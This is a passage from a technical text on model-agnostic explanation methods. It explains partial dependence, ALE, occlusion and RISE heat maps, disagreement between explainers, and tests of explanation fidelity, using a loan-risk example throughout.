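In the example above, we know that the formula is x₁ × x₂ everywhere, so the partial dependence line is at least a correct average of it. With a trained black box, we have no such knowledge. Training compares the model's predictions with outcomes only for real cases, and these three models are identical on every real case in the example:

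| Model | Partial dependence on x₁ | ALE for x₁ before centring |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ × x₂ | 0.5x₁ | x₁²/2 |
| x₁² | x₁² | x₁² |
| x₂² | 1/3 (flat) | 0 (flat) |

A learning algorithm's design and chance determine which of these models it produces, since no data can distinguish them. As with interventional SHAP scores, the plots differ only because the models treat impossible cases differently. ALE has the same problem here, because even a tiny change in x₁ alone produces an impossible case. It works better when features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, since the data then contain cases where one feature is slightly higher than the other. It also needs features with many values. If late payments and high debt always occurred together, changing only one of them would always create an impossible applicant.

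In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) include ALE among the methods that suffer from extrapolation, or making predictions outside the range of the training data. They agree that ALE reduces the problem, because the inputs it gives the model stay close to real cases. Their examples of what unrestricted changes to feature values can create include retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

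Hooker and Mentch (2019) explain why flexible models go wrong on such cases in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (journal version: Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*). In one experiment, they generated 200 cases with two features, x₁ and x₂, that had a correlation of 0.9. The outcome depended only on x₁. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on these cases. Near the data, the forest's predictions correctly changed only with x₁. Further away, they also changed with x₂.

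This happens because a forest considers only some of the features at each split, so some splits have to use x₂. On real cases x₂ works nearly as well, because it is usually close to x₁. But in an impossible case with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9, the right prediction is 0.1. Trees that split on x₁ group this case with real cases in which both features are low and predict about 0.1, while trees that split on x₂ group it with cases in which both are high and predict about 0.9. If half the trees split on each feature, the forest predicts about 0.5, and x₂ seems to have added 0.4.

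Neural networks' errors are less predictable. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of this kind, predictions varied much more away from the data than near it. A partial dependence curve averages over both regions, so retraining the network can change the curve a great deal even if predictions for real cases barely change.

In simulations, Apley trained neural networks on 200 cases with two strongly correlated features and repeated this 50 times with new data. The networks were about as accurate as the noise in the data allowed. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of much use. A model's high accuracy on real cases therefore does not show that its partial dependence curve is right.

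Linear models don't have this problem in Hooker and Mentch's simulations, because they extend the same straight line beyond the data and the true relationship was also linear. The plots are misleading when a flexible model is trained on correlated features, which is common in practice.

The same problem affects permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy a model loses when someone shuffles one feature's values among the cases. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a medical model includes sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy status creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In a simulation with ten features, two highly correlated features scored higher than three others that had the same effect on the outcome, both in random forests and in neural networks.

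They recommend methods that avoid such cases, such as shuffling the feature and then training a new model on the shuffled data. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after retraining. Part of this drop in importance can be legitimate, because the new model can use other features that carry the same information. Retraining therefore measures what a feature adds to the others, not how the original model uses it.

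### Signs of an unreliable curve

Many plots have small marks along the horizontal axis to show where the data lie. If there are few marks under part of a curve, that part is based on little evidence. But a curve can be unreliable even where there are many marks. In the x₁ × x₂ example, the marks would be spread evenly from 0 to 1, even though almost all the cases the explainer used were impossible.

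Individual curves give a better check. Goldstein and colleagues mark each curve with a dot at the case's actual value of the feature. If the curves fan out or cross near their dots, the model probably has an interaction that affects real cases. If they do so only far from their dots, extrapolation is a likely cause.

For example, Goldstein and colleagues used a neural network to predict the quality of about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. For many wines with little alcohol, predicted quality fell as pH increased, then rose again. The rising part of the curves had no dots, so the data contained no low-alcohol wines with pH that high. They think the network had probably carried over the upward trend from wines with more alcohol.

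Extrapolation is not always wrong. In one of their simulations, the training data contained no cases in which both features were positive, yet the forest's curves still had roughly the shape of the true formula in that region. But an analyst with a real black box cannot tell whether this has happened without data there.

Hooker and Mentch draw each individual curve as a solid line only where the feature's value is plausible given the case's other features. This requires estimating the plausible range, which is hard with many features. They also warn against averaging only the solid parts, because different cases would contribute at different points along the axis. The average would then mix in the effects of the other features, as averaging the predictions of real cases does.

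Another check is to compare the partial dependence and ALE curves, which have the same shape if the features are independent. In Apley's census example they were nearly identical, so the choice hardly mattered. If they differ, the analyst should look for correlated features that interact or for extrapolation. But a difference doesn't prove that the ALE curve is the better summary. For correlated features that the model multiplies together, Apley considers the debate over the right single-feature curve "largely academic", since one should look at both features at once when they interact strongly.

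### Surfaces for two features

A two-feature surface shows the prediction for every combination of two features' values, usually as a coloured map or as contour lines. The partial dependence version replaces both features in every case and averages the predictions:

PD(v, w) = (1/N) Σ f(v, w, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ covers all features except those two. If the lender has a cut-off, the map also shows where the prediction crosses it, and so which combinations of the two features lead to refusal. People often call this a decision surface.

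The loan model's surface has four cells, one for each kind of applicant. The model has no other features to average over, so the surface shows the whole model. It shows directly which two features interact, while the individual curves show this only if someone labels or colours them by debt.

Plotting the training cases on a surface also shows which combinations of feature values occur. For x₁ × x₂, all the cases would lie on the diagonal, and the reader could see that the rest of the surface has no data. Apley's plots mark empty cells with black rectangles.

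The two-feature version of ALE shows only the interaction between the features, leaving out the effect each has on its own. For each cell of the grid, it measures how much the prediction changes when one feature increases, at both levels of the other feature, and takes the difference. For the loan model, the interaction is (70 − 20) − (30 − 10) = 30. After the method removes the single-feature effects, the surface is +7.5 for applicants with neither problem or both, and −7.5 for those with only one. These values match the pair term of the explainable boosting machine.

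Apley's census model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. At age 75, going from 35 to 80 working hours a week raised the predicted log-odds of a high income by about 0.6, which was less than the increase for younger people. The ALE surface fell by 0.5 over the same range because it leaves out the separate curve for hours, which rose by more than that. A reader who doesn't know this could easily take the fall to mean that longer hours made a high income less likely.

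Surfaces take more computation than curves. With 50 values per feature, a partial dependence surface needs 2,500 queries per case, while an ALE surface needs four.

### What stays hidden with many features

A model with 20 features has 20 single-feature curves and 190 two-feature surfaces, and one with 100 features has 4,950 surfaces. Few people would look at them all, so the analyst has to choose and may miss a pair that matters. Individual curves that fan out can show that a feature interacts with others, and colouring the curves by each of the other features in turn may show which ones.

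Even a complete set of two-feature surfaces can miss an interaction among three or more features, because each surface averages over the features it leaves out. For example, a model might use three yes-or-no features whose eight combinations are equally common, and predict a risk of 50 per cent if an odd number of the features are present and 30 per cent otherwise. Every partial dependence curve and every two-feature surface would then be flat at 40 per cent. A lender who saw only these plots would conclude that the model ignored all three features, although changing any one of them always moves the prediction by 20 percentage points.

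The individual curves would reveal a problem with this conclusion, since half of them rise from 30 to 50 and the other half fall from 50 to 30. But colouring them by either of the other two features alone wouldn't explain the pattern, because each colour would include equal numbers of rising and falling curves. The analyst would have to colour them by both features together.

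## Making heat maps by hiding parts of an image

Partial dependence and ALE curves need features that mean the same thing in every case, as income does. The brightness of a given pixel has no fixed meaning across images, so explainers for images usually score the regions of a single picture. They hide part of the picture, query the model again and record the output. Colouring each region by its score produces a heat map.

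Many other heat maps, like Grad-CAM's, are not model-agnostic because they need access to the model's internals. They use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the pixels or in the network's internal signals. Researchers sometimes use "model-agnostic" differently. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which makes heat maps for models that write text about images, describes them as model-agnostic because the method fits any model of that type, although it needs the model's gradients and attention weights. Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, notes that methods that rely on queries alone require a lot of computation.

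### Covering one patch at a time

The simplest method is occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know whether a network recognised the object itself or relied on its surroundings, so they moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability the network gave the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square covered the face but not a ball in the picture, the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

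The score of patch i is usually the drop in the output:

sᵢ = f(x) − f(x with patch i covered)

The number of queries depends on the size of the patch and how far it moves each time. If the image is d pixels wide, the patch p pixels wide and each step s pixels long, the patch has (d − p)/s + 1 positions along each side, rounded down. Networks often take images 224 pixels wide. A 64-pixel patch that moves 8 pixels at a time has 21 positions along each side, which makes 441 queries. A 29-pixel patch that moves 3 pixels at a time has 66, which makes 4,356. (The uncovered image takes one more.)

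### When two patches carry the same evidence

Suppose a picture has three patches, A, B and C, and the model outputs 0.9 if A or B is visible and 0 otherwise. If the explainer covers only A, the output stays at 0.9 because B is still visible. Covering only B or only C changes nothing either. All three patches score zero and the map is blank, although the model would output 0 if both A and B were covered.

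Occlusion misses repeated evidence because it compares the full image only with copies that are each missing one patch. Photographs often contain such evidence. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) give the example of a white fence that fills much of the image. Even hiding a patch 53 pixels wide barely lowered the network's probability for the right class, so the map was almost blank.

If the model needed both A and B, occlusion would instead overstate their combined effect. Covering either one would reduce the output from 0.9 to 0, so each would score 0.9 and the scores would add up to twice the output. Removing the loan applicant's features one at a time counted their interaction twice for the same reason.

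### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many parts of the image at once. Their method, randomized input sampling for explanation, queries the model on thousands of copies of the image, each with a different random mask. A pixel's score is the average output over the copies in which it is visible. The formula is

S(u) = [1 / (m × N)] × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(u)

Here I is the image, u is a pixel and N is the number of masks. Mᵢ(u) is the share of the pixel's brightness that mask i keeps, from 0 to 1, and I ⊙ Mᵢ is the masked image. The constant m is the average value of the masks, which is 0.5 if they keep each pixel half the time.

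Masking every pixel separately would allow too many combinations to sample well, and slight changes to scattered pixels can greatly alter a network's output. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw each mask on a 7 × 7 grid and keep each cell with a probability of one half. They enlarge the grid to the size of the image, which softens the edges of the cells, and shift it by a random number of pixels.

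Each mask takes one query. The experiments used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for the ResNet50 network. That is about 9 and 18 times as many queries as occlusion takes with the 64-pixel patch.

The three-patch example has eight possible masks, all equally likely. Four of them keep A, and the output is 0.9 for all four, so A scores 0.9. B scores 0.9 for the same reason. Four masks also keep C, but one of these hides both A and B, so the outputs are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0. C's score is their average, 0.675.

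| Patch | Occlusion | RISE | LIME or SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 0.675 | 0 |

The last column assumes that LIME weights all eight masks equally and that SHAP uses the fully hidden image as its reference. With a very small kernel width, LIME's map would approach the blank occlusion map, because only copies with one patch missing would have much weight.

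These RISE scores are exact because they use every mask. With 100 random masks, the gap of 0.225 between A and C would have a standard error of about 0.11, and C would outscore A in about one run in fifty. With 4,000 masks, the standard error falls to 0.017. Real photographs are harder, and Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that RISE sometimes produces noisy maps, especially when the objects in an image vary in size. But *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanations for object detectors, describes RISE maps as noise-free.

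### What the colours measure

A heat map is easier to read than a table of scores for numbered patches because the reader recognises the highlighted place at once. But the reader can't tell from the picture what the colours measure.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the softened edges, a RISE score is the mean prediction when the pixel is visible. An irrelevant patch therefore scores the mean prediction over all masks, which is 0.675 in the example, rather than zero. A reader who took C's score as its contribution to the output would think C mattered three-quarters as much as A. Subtracting 0.675 from every score makes the scores easier to read, giving 0.225 for A and B and 0 for C.

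C's score also depends on how much the masks hide. C would score 0.459 if they kept each patch 30 per cent of the time, and 0.891 if they kept it 90 per cent of the time, almost the same as A and B, which would still score 0.9. A program that stretches the colours from the lowest score to the highest would draw all these maps identically, with C in the coldest colour and A and B in the hottest.

Papers also differ in which colour marks the important pixels. In the RISE maps of Petsiuk and colleagues, it is red. Zeiler and Fergus plot the probability that remains after covering each place, so the important places are blue. The occlusion maps in *Grad-CAM* (2016) show the change in the score when each place is covered. Blue again marks places where the score falls, and red marks places where it rises, perhaps because they contain evidence for another class. Someone used to RISE maps could easily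 read either of the others backwards.

### Patch size

The right patch size depends on the size of the object, which isn't known in advance. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on an otherwise empty image 224 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps, because each left enough of the ball visible for the network to recognise it. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball.

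They then measured the effect on 1,735 photographs that all of their networks classified correctly, comparing maps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. The first column compares maps made with a 29-pixel patch with those made with patches of 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels. The second compares a 53-pixel patch with patches one pixel smaller or larger. For comparison, the last column shows the effect of rerunning LIME with a different random seed. The "robust" networks had extra training to resist small changes to pixels.

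| Network | Large change in patch size | One-pixel change | LIME, new random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

Large changes in patch size clearly affect the maps, though for the ordinary ResNet-50 they have less effect than changing LIME's random seed. One-pixel changes hardly alter how the maps look, but they can affect how accurately the maps locate the object. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the average localisation error was 0.46, and the error for a given image varied by about 0.12 when the patch size changed by one pixel.

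*Grad-CAM* tried six patch sizes, from 10 to 90 pixels, and chose 35 as a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. That choice was based on how the maps look, and a smooth map can still misrepresent the model. RISE also requires choosing a size. Its cells are 32 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, so it has trouble separating details much smaller than that.

### What replaces the hidden region

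Every pixel in an image needs a value, so the explainer has to fill the hidden region with something, such as black, grey or a blurred version of the original. This filling acts like the reference in SHAP, where a feature scores zero if the reference has the same value. For example, filling the region with black hides the outline of a black sheep but not its colour.

The filling itself can also affect the model's answer. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. As they blacked out more patches, a ResNet-50's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the model's wrong answers had little to do with the photograph. The answers changed quickly even when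 the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first, so the black squares themselves probably caused much of the change.

To see how this affects explanations, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different filling colours and compared the most important patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet-50, the lists agreed barely more than random lists would. They did not test RISE, but it hides about half the image in a typical query, so it could have the same problem. The soft edges of its masks may help, since they look less like a crossword.

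Blurring also avoids sharp edges. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon, and that this is less of a problem on a blurred background. But a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred region contained, and then hiding it has too little effect.

Jain and colleagues found a cleaner solution for vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them as a set. The explainer can drop patches from the set, so it doesn't have to choose a colour to fill them with. However, this changes how the model runs, so the method is no longer model-agnostic. Retraining a ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out also reduced the problem, but the resulting maps describe the retrained network, not the original.

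With an ordinary black box, the analyst can at least make the map several times, filling the hidden parts of the image differently each time, and see which regions always stand out. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that researchers should always report a heat map together with the assumptions behind it, because every method of this kind makes some.

### Maps for current vision models

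Recent work applies the same methods to models that do more than name an object. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) uses masks based on RISE to explain π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Each mask divides the image into 7 × 7 cells, keeps each cell with a probability of 30 per cent and replaces the rest with a blurred image. π0.5 gives no class probability, so the map averages differences in the model's output instead. The paper uses only 100 masks per map, against the 8,000 that Petsiuk and colleagues used for ResNet50. Using so few makes it practical to produce a map for each step of a robot's task, but gives chance more influence on the scores.

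Other researchers hide whole objects instead of squares. *VLA-Trace* (2026) covers the target object, the robot's gripper, its body or the background in the camera images of several robot models, including π0.5, and tests how well the models then perform their tasks. Its main results are averages over several ways of filling the covered area. Averaging makes the results depend less on any one filling, but the average alone doesn't show how much the results varied between fillings.

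*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) studies six vision-language models, which answer questions about images. If the question is whether the picture contains a spoon, one program finds the spoon, another traces its outline, and the explainer blurs that region to see whether the model was using it. Fitting the hidden region to the object removes the need to choose a patch size, but makes the test depend on the program that looks for the object. That program found nothing for about 19 per cent of one set of questions, many of them about charts. In those cases the explainer blurred the whole image, which can't show where the evidence was.

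### Where, but not what

Even a correct heat map shows only which region of the image mattered, not which property of that region. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50 also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that the network may have associated the dark colour with cows because its training data contained few black sheep.

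That is plausible, but the map would look much the same if the network had reacted to the animal's shape or posture. Hiding the sheep removes its colour, shape and texture at once, so the change in score doesn't show which of them the network used.

An analyst could test the colour by making the sheep white in an image editor and querying the model again. If the probability of "cow" dropped, the colour mattered, at least in this photograph. If it didn't, the analyst could alter the posture or texture next. These tests also need only the model's inputs and outputs, but unlike a heat map, they require someone to choose which properties to change.

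The same ambiguity affects maps that highlight the place people expect. Zhou (2023), in *Post Hoc, Local and Model-Agnostic Explanations*, quotes a medical paper that took a heat map over a tumour to show that the classifier had based its decision on the cancerous region. Even if the map is right about the region, the classifier may have used the region's brightness or sharpness rather than the features a radiologist would look for. A doctor who sees the tumour highlighted could easily assume that the classifier used the same features as a radiologist.

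## Checking an explanation against the model

A lender can test an explanation of a black-box model by querying the model as often as it likes and checking whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. This is useful because the lender can't look up the correct explanation for comparison.

These tests have no agreed pass mark. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) reviewed fifteen literature surveys. It found criteria such as fidelity to the model and stability, meaning that identical cases get identical explanations, but no threshold for an acceptable result on any of them. The lender therefore has to decide in advance what would count as a failure.

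### Repeating the run and varying the settings

The easiest check is to explain the same case again with a new random seed. The explainer fails if a leading feature drops out of the list or changes sign, as happened when LIME explained the sepsis predictions. Drawing more samples often makes the explanation more stable. An explainer that uses no random sampling always passes, even if it describes the model badly.

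The second check varies the settings that the analyst chose, such as LIME's kernel width or SHAP's background data. The scores normally change somewhat, because changing a setting slightly changes the question being answered, so the analyst checks whether the reader's conclusion changes too. For the applicant with both problems, LIME gives late payments between 35 and 50 points, but they always rank above debt and both features always raise the risk. The lender can report the order and direction with some confidence, but not the exact points.

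The applicant with late payments and low debt, whose predicted risk is 30 per cent, is a harder case. When LIME weights all four files equally, late payments score +35 and low debt scores −25. With a very narrow kernel, the scores are +20 and −40, so low debt becomes the most important feature. The "main factor" reported for this applicant therefore depends on the kernel width.

### Comparing explainers

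With all four kinds of applicant as background data, SHAP gives the same applicant +13.75 for late payments and −16.25 for low debt. It therefore ranks debt first, while LIME with equal weights ranks late payments first. Neither ranking is wrong, since the two methods measure different things, but a loan officer who sees both may not know which to rely on.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explainers disagree. To judge disagreement, the data scientists compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each score was positive or negative. All but one thought the sizes of the scores were not comparable between methods.

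The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a set of features that the user selects. Two explainers can therefore agree on one measure and disagree on another. For our applicant, with k = 2, LIME and SHAP choose the same features with the same signs but in opposite order, so their feature agreement and sign agreement are 1 and their rank agreement is 0.

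Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on two tabular datasets, a set of news sentences and a set of photographs. They drew enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so chance is unlikely to account for much of the disagreement between the methods.

For a neural network trained on one of the tables, which described criminal defendants by seven features, ten of the fifteen pairs of explainers gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. On the news sentences, rank agreement among the top eleven words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well when both scored the same outlined regions (rank correlation 0.90), but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels showed almost no agreement (0.001). Disagreement tended to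 grow with the number of features, and it was similar or stronger for neural networks compared with logistic regression.

Some of these measures can give high scores by chance. Two random lists of five features chosen from the same seven share 3.6 features on average, a feature agreement of 0.71.

The researchers also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, people chose Kernel SHAP in 67 per cent of the cases where it was an option, and Gradient × Input, one of the gradient methods, in 7 per cent. They often cited a method's theory or how recent it was, or said that one explanation matched their intuition about the defendant, but none of these reasons is evidence about what the model did.

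Fourteen of the participants said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore refers to twelve of these fourteen people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree more about them. This training changes the black box, and agreement between explainers is weak evidence that their explanations match the model. On the loan model, for example, partial dependence and equally weighted LIME agree exactly, but both miss the interaction.

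When two explainers disagree, the analyst should first check whether they use the same reference cases and answer the same question. If they do, at least one of them is wrong or badly set up.

### Changing the features an explanation names

If an explanation attributes a prediction to late payments, the analyst can change the late payments and query the model again. The explanation fails this check if changing a high-scoring feature leaves the output the same, or if changing a low-scoring feature moves the output a lot.

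SHAP scored two features wrongly in the small model from Létoffé and colleagues. It gave feature A a score of 0, although changing A affects the output, and feature B a score of 0.25, although changing B does not.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss evidence that two features share, as with image patches A and B, either of which was enough for the classifier. Changing features in groups helps avoid this. Faithfulness correlation, a common measure, changes many random groups of features and correlates the change in the output with the sum of each group's scores. In the table, one or both problems are removed from the loan applicant who has both. The SHAP scores use the problem-free applicant as the reference, and the removal scores come from deleting each feature separately.

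| Problem removed | Actual fall in risk | Sum of SHAP scores | Sum of removal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| High debt | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Both | 60 | 60 | 90 |

The SHAP scores are correct for removing both problems but 15 points off for removing either one alone. The removal scores are correct for either one alone, but their total is 30 points off for removing both. No pair of scores could match all three rows, because 50 and 40 don't add up to 60. Yet the correlations are 0.97 for SHAP and 0.94 for the removal scores, so a lender that looked only at the correlation would not notice these errors.

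Replacing features to check an explanation can create impossible cases. Retraining the model without the supposedly important features avoids this problem, but it tests a new model rather than the one being explained. Krishna and colleagues also point out that people who use explainers often have no access to the model they would need to retrain.

### Testing the explainer on a known model

An analyst can also run the whole procedure on a model whose workings are known, such as the loan formula. This makes failures easy to see, such as a negative score for late payments when they can only raise the risk.

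Selbæk and Hammer caught an error of this kind while developing their study. When LIME explains a numerical prediction, the standard program stores two copies of the coefficients, one with the signs reversed. Reading the wrong copy makes features that raise the prediction appear to lower it, and vice versa. Repeating the run would not have revealed the error, because the signs would have been wrong every time. Selbæk and Hammer now run an automatic test that applies LIME to a model whose prediction rises with one feature and checks that the feature's coefficient is positive.

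TreeSHAP scores explain the predicted probability for some common tree classifiers, but an analyst may assume that they explain the log odds. Adding the scores for one case to the explainer's baseline value exposes the mistake, because the total doesn't match the prediction on the assumed scale.

However, this sum can't show that the explainer divided the prediction correctly. Adding SHAP's scores of 21.25 and 16.25 to the average of 32.5 gives the applicant's 70, but so would adding 37.5 for late payments and 0 for debt.

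An explainer that works on a simple formula can fail on a model with a hundred correlated features, so the test model should have interactions and correlations like those the analyst expects in the real one. An auditor also has to consider that people can manipulate explanations to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature.

### Rebuilding the predictions

A more demanding test is to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation alone. Selbæk and Hammer proposed a version of this test in a September 2026 preprint. It resembles studies in which people try to predict a model's output from explanations, but uses a fixed calculation instead of people.

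For the loan model, the partial dependence curve for late payments goes from 15 to 50, and the one for debt from 20 to 45. Both average 32.5, so late payments move the prediction 17.5 points above or below the average and debt moves it 12.5 points. For the applicant with both problems, the rebuilt prediction is

32.5 + 17.5 + 12.5 = 62.5

The black box predicts 70, so the rebuilt prediction is 7.5 points off. The rebuilt predictions for the other three applicants are off by the same amount, so the squared errors add up to 4 × 7.5² = 225. The squared differences between the black box's four predictions and their average add up to 2,075. R² is therefore 1 − 225/2,075, or about 0.89, so the curves reproduce about 89 per cent of the variance in the model's predictions.

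The remaining 11 per cent is the interaction. Because the two features are independent here, no other sum of single-feature curves could do better. The test thus helps to distinguish a low score caused by a poor explanation from one caused by a model that single-feature curves can't describe.

SHAP and LIME produce scores for individual cases, so Selbæk and Hammer average each feature's scores over cases with similar values to get a curve. In the loan model, late payments have SHAP scores of 13.75 and 21.25 for the two kinds of applicant who have them. The average is 17.5, the same as for partial dependence. (LIME's coefficients are slopes, so they first have to be multiplied by how far the case is from the feature's average.)

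Selbæk and Hammer then add up the curves rather than training a second model to combine them, because a flexible model might make up for a bad explanation by learning the patterns the explanation missed.

### SHAP, LIME and the plotted curves compared

Selbæk and Hammer applied the test to thirteen real datasets and four types of model: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The first column of the table gives the agreement with the black box on cases that the explainer had not used. The second gives the agreement after the researchers multiplied each curve by its best-fitting constant. The last gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for the rebuilt predictions against the actual outcomes.

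| Explainer | Agreement with the model (R²) | R² after rescaling | Predicting outcomes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, and an additive model trained directly on the outcomes had 0.900. When the researchers shuffled the values within each curve, R² fell below zero for all four explainers, which means the rebuilt predictions were worse than always guessing the model's average prediction. The scores therefore depend on what the explanations contain.

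LIME scores low partly because it penalises large coefficients, which makes its effects too small. If the loan model's two curves were half their proper height, the rebuilt prediction for the applicant with both problems would be 47.5, and R² would fall from 0.89 to 0.67. Doubling the curves would restore R² to 0.89. The halved curves would still show the direction of each effect and which feature matters more, but a reader who took the points literally would underestimate both effects.

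SHAP's lead over partial dependence comes from correlated features. In the earlier model, x₁ × x₂, the two features were always equal. For someone with 0.9 on both, the model predicts 0.81, and its average prediction is 0.33. Each partial dependence curve adds 0.2 to that average, so the rebuilt prediction is only 0.73. SHAP gives each feature a score of 0.24, half the difference between 0.33 and 0.81. Everyone else with x₁ = 0.9 has the same scores, so averaging the scores doesn't change them, and the rebuilt prediction is 0.81.

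If the features were independent, people with x₁ = 0.9 would have all sorts of values of x₂. Averaging their SHAP scores would then remove the interaction and leave the partial dependence curve. The experiments fit this account. On five artificial datasets with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence every time, by 0.005 on average. It did better on twelve of the thirteen real datasets, by 0.096 on average.

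Accumulated local effects also handle the x₁ × x₂ example perfectly, but on the real data their lead over partial dependence was only 0.011, which could be due to chance. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the method benefits from how it handles correlated features but does worse when features interact, though they didn't test this.

An explanation can reconstruct a model's predictions well and still credit the wrong feature. The model 10 + 60L uses only late payments (L), which always occurred together with high debt in the data. One version of SHAP gave late payments all 30 points, and another gave each feature 15. Both versions rebuild every prediction exactly, but only the first shows the applicant that the model ignores debt. Selbæk and Hammer compared two versions of TreeSHAP and found almost no difference in R².

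### Limits of the reconstruction test

The test only adds up single-feature curves, so an explanation gets no credit for describing an interaction. Even if a small tree reproduced the loan model exactly, its score wouldn't reflect that advantage. The test also doesn't measure readability, so an explanation spread over forty features could score very well.

Selbæk and Hammer also left out one dataset because partial dependence did so badly on a single model that the result dominated the averages. They admit that this removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. They always sorted SHAP and LIME scores into twenty groups of similar feature values, without checking whether a different number of groups would change the results.

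Their conclusion that adding up the curves without rescaling them lowers R² by only 1 to 2 per cent, for correlations typical of real tables, seems too favourable. That figure comes from artificial data with a correlation of 0.3. On their real datasets, rescaling raised the average R² for partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15 per cent.

They also think their results are some evidence against Rudin's call for interpretable models. The black boxes predicted outcomes better than the additive model did, and the SHAP reconstruction came close to the additive model, so a lender could use a black box for its accuracy and still see most of what an additive model would show. But they attribute the remaining gap between the reconstruction and the black box to interactions, so a reader of the added-up curves would not see what makes the black box better. The additive model also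 had no terms for pairs of features, which an explainable boosting machine can have, so the study may overstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model.

### Quality scores that prefer damaged explanations

Researchers have proposed many other scores for the quality of explanations. Selbæk and Hammer tested five of them, along with their own, by deliberately damaging explanations. They added random noise to the curves, or shuffled each curve's values so that the effects were matched to the wrong feature values. A useful score should be higher for the intact explanation than for the damaged one, which would happen half the time with a random score.

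| Quality score | Preferred intact to shuffled | Average over all kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Reconstruction | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 34.7% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Complexity | 28.3% | 32.4% |

Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Infidelity compares the feature scores with the effects of small random changes to the input. Infidelity usually detected noise but gave better scores to the shuffled explanations. Selbæk and Hammer say this is because shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects, which mostly determine infidelity.

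Explanations score better on sparseness and complexity when they concentrate on a few features, whether or not those are the right ones. For our loan applicant, SHAP gives late payments and debt 21.25 and 16.25 points. A false explanation that gave all 37.5 points to late payments and none to debt would score better on both measures. Noise often improves the scores too, since it tends to inflate one feature at random. Short explanations may well be easier to read, but a benchmark that lists these scores next to fidelity can make a worse explanation look better.

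The reconstruction test did about as well as faithfulness correlation, and the difference could be due to chance. Selbæk and Hammer point out that damaging the curves may favor some scores over others. Even so, a score used to measure fidelity is flawed if it rates shuffled explanations above unshuffled ones.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Someone who has been refused a loan usually wants to know what would happen if a particular feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP scores can't reliably show this for flexible models.

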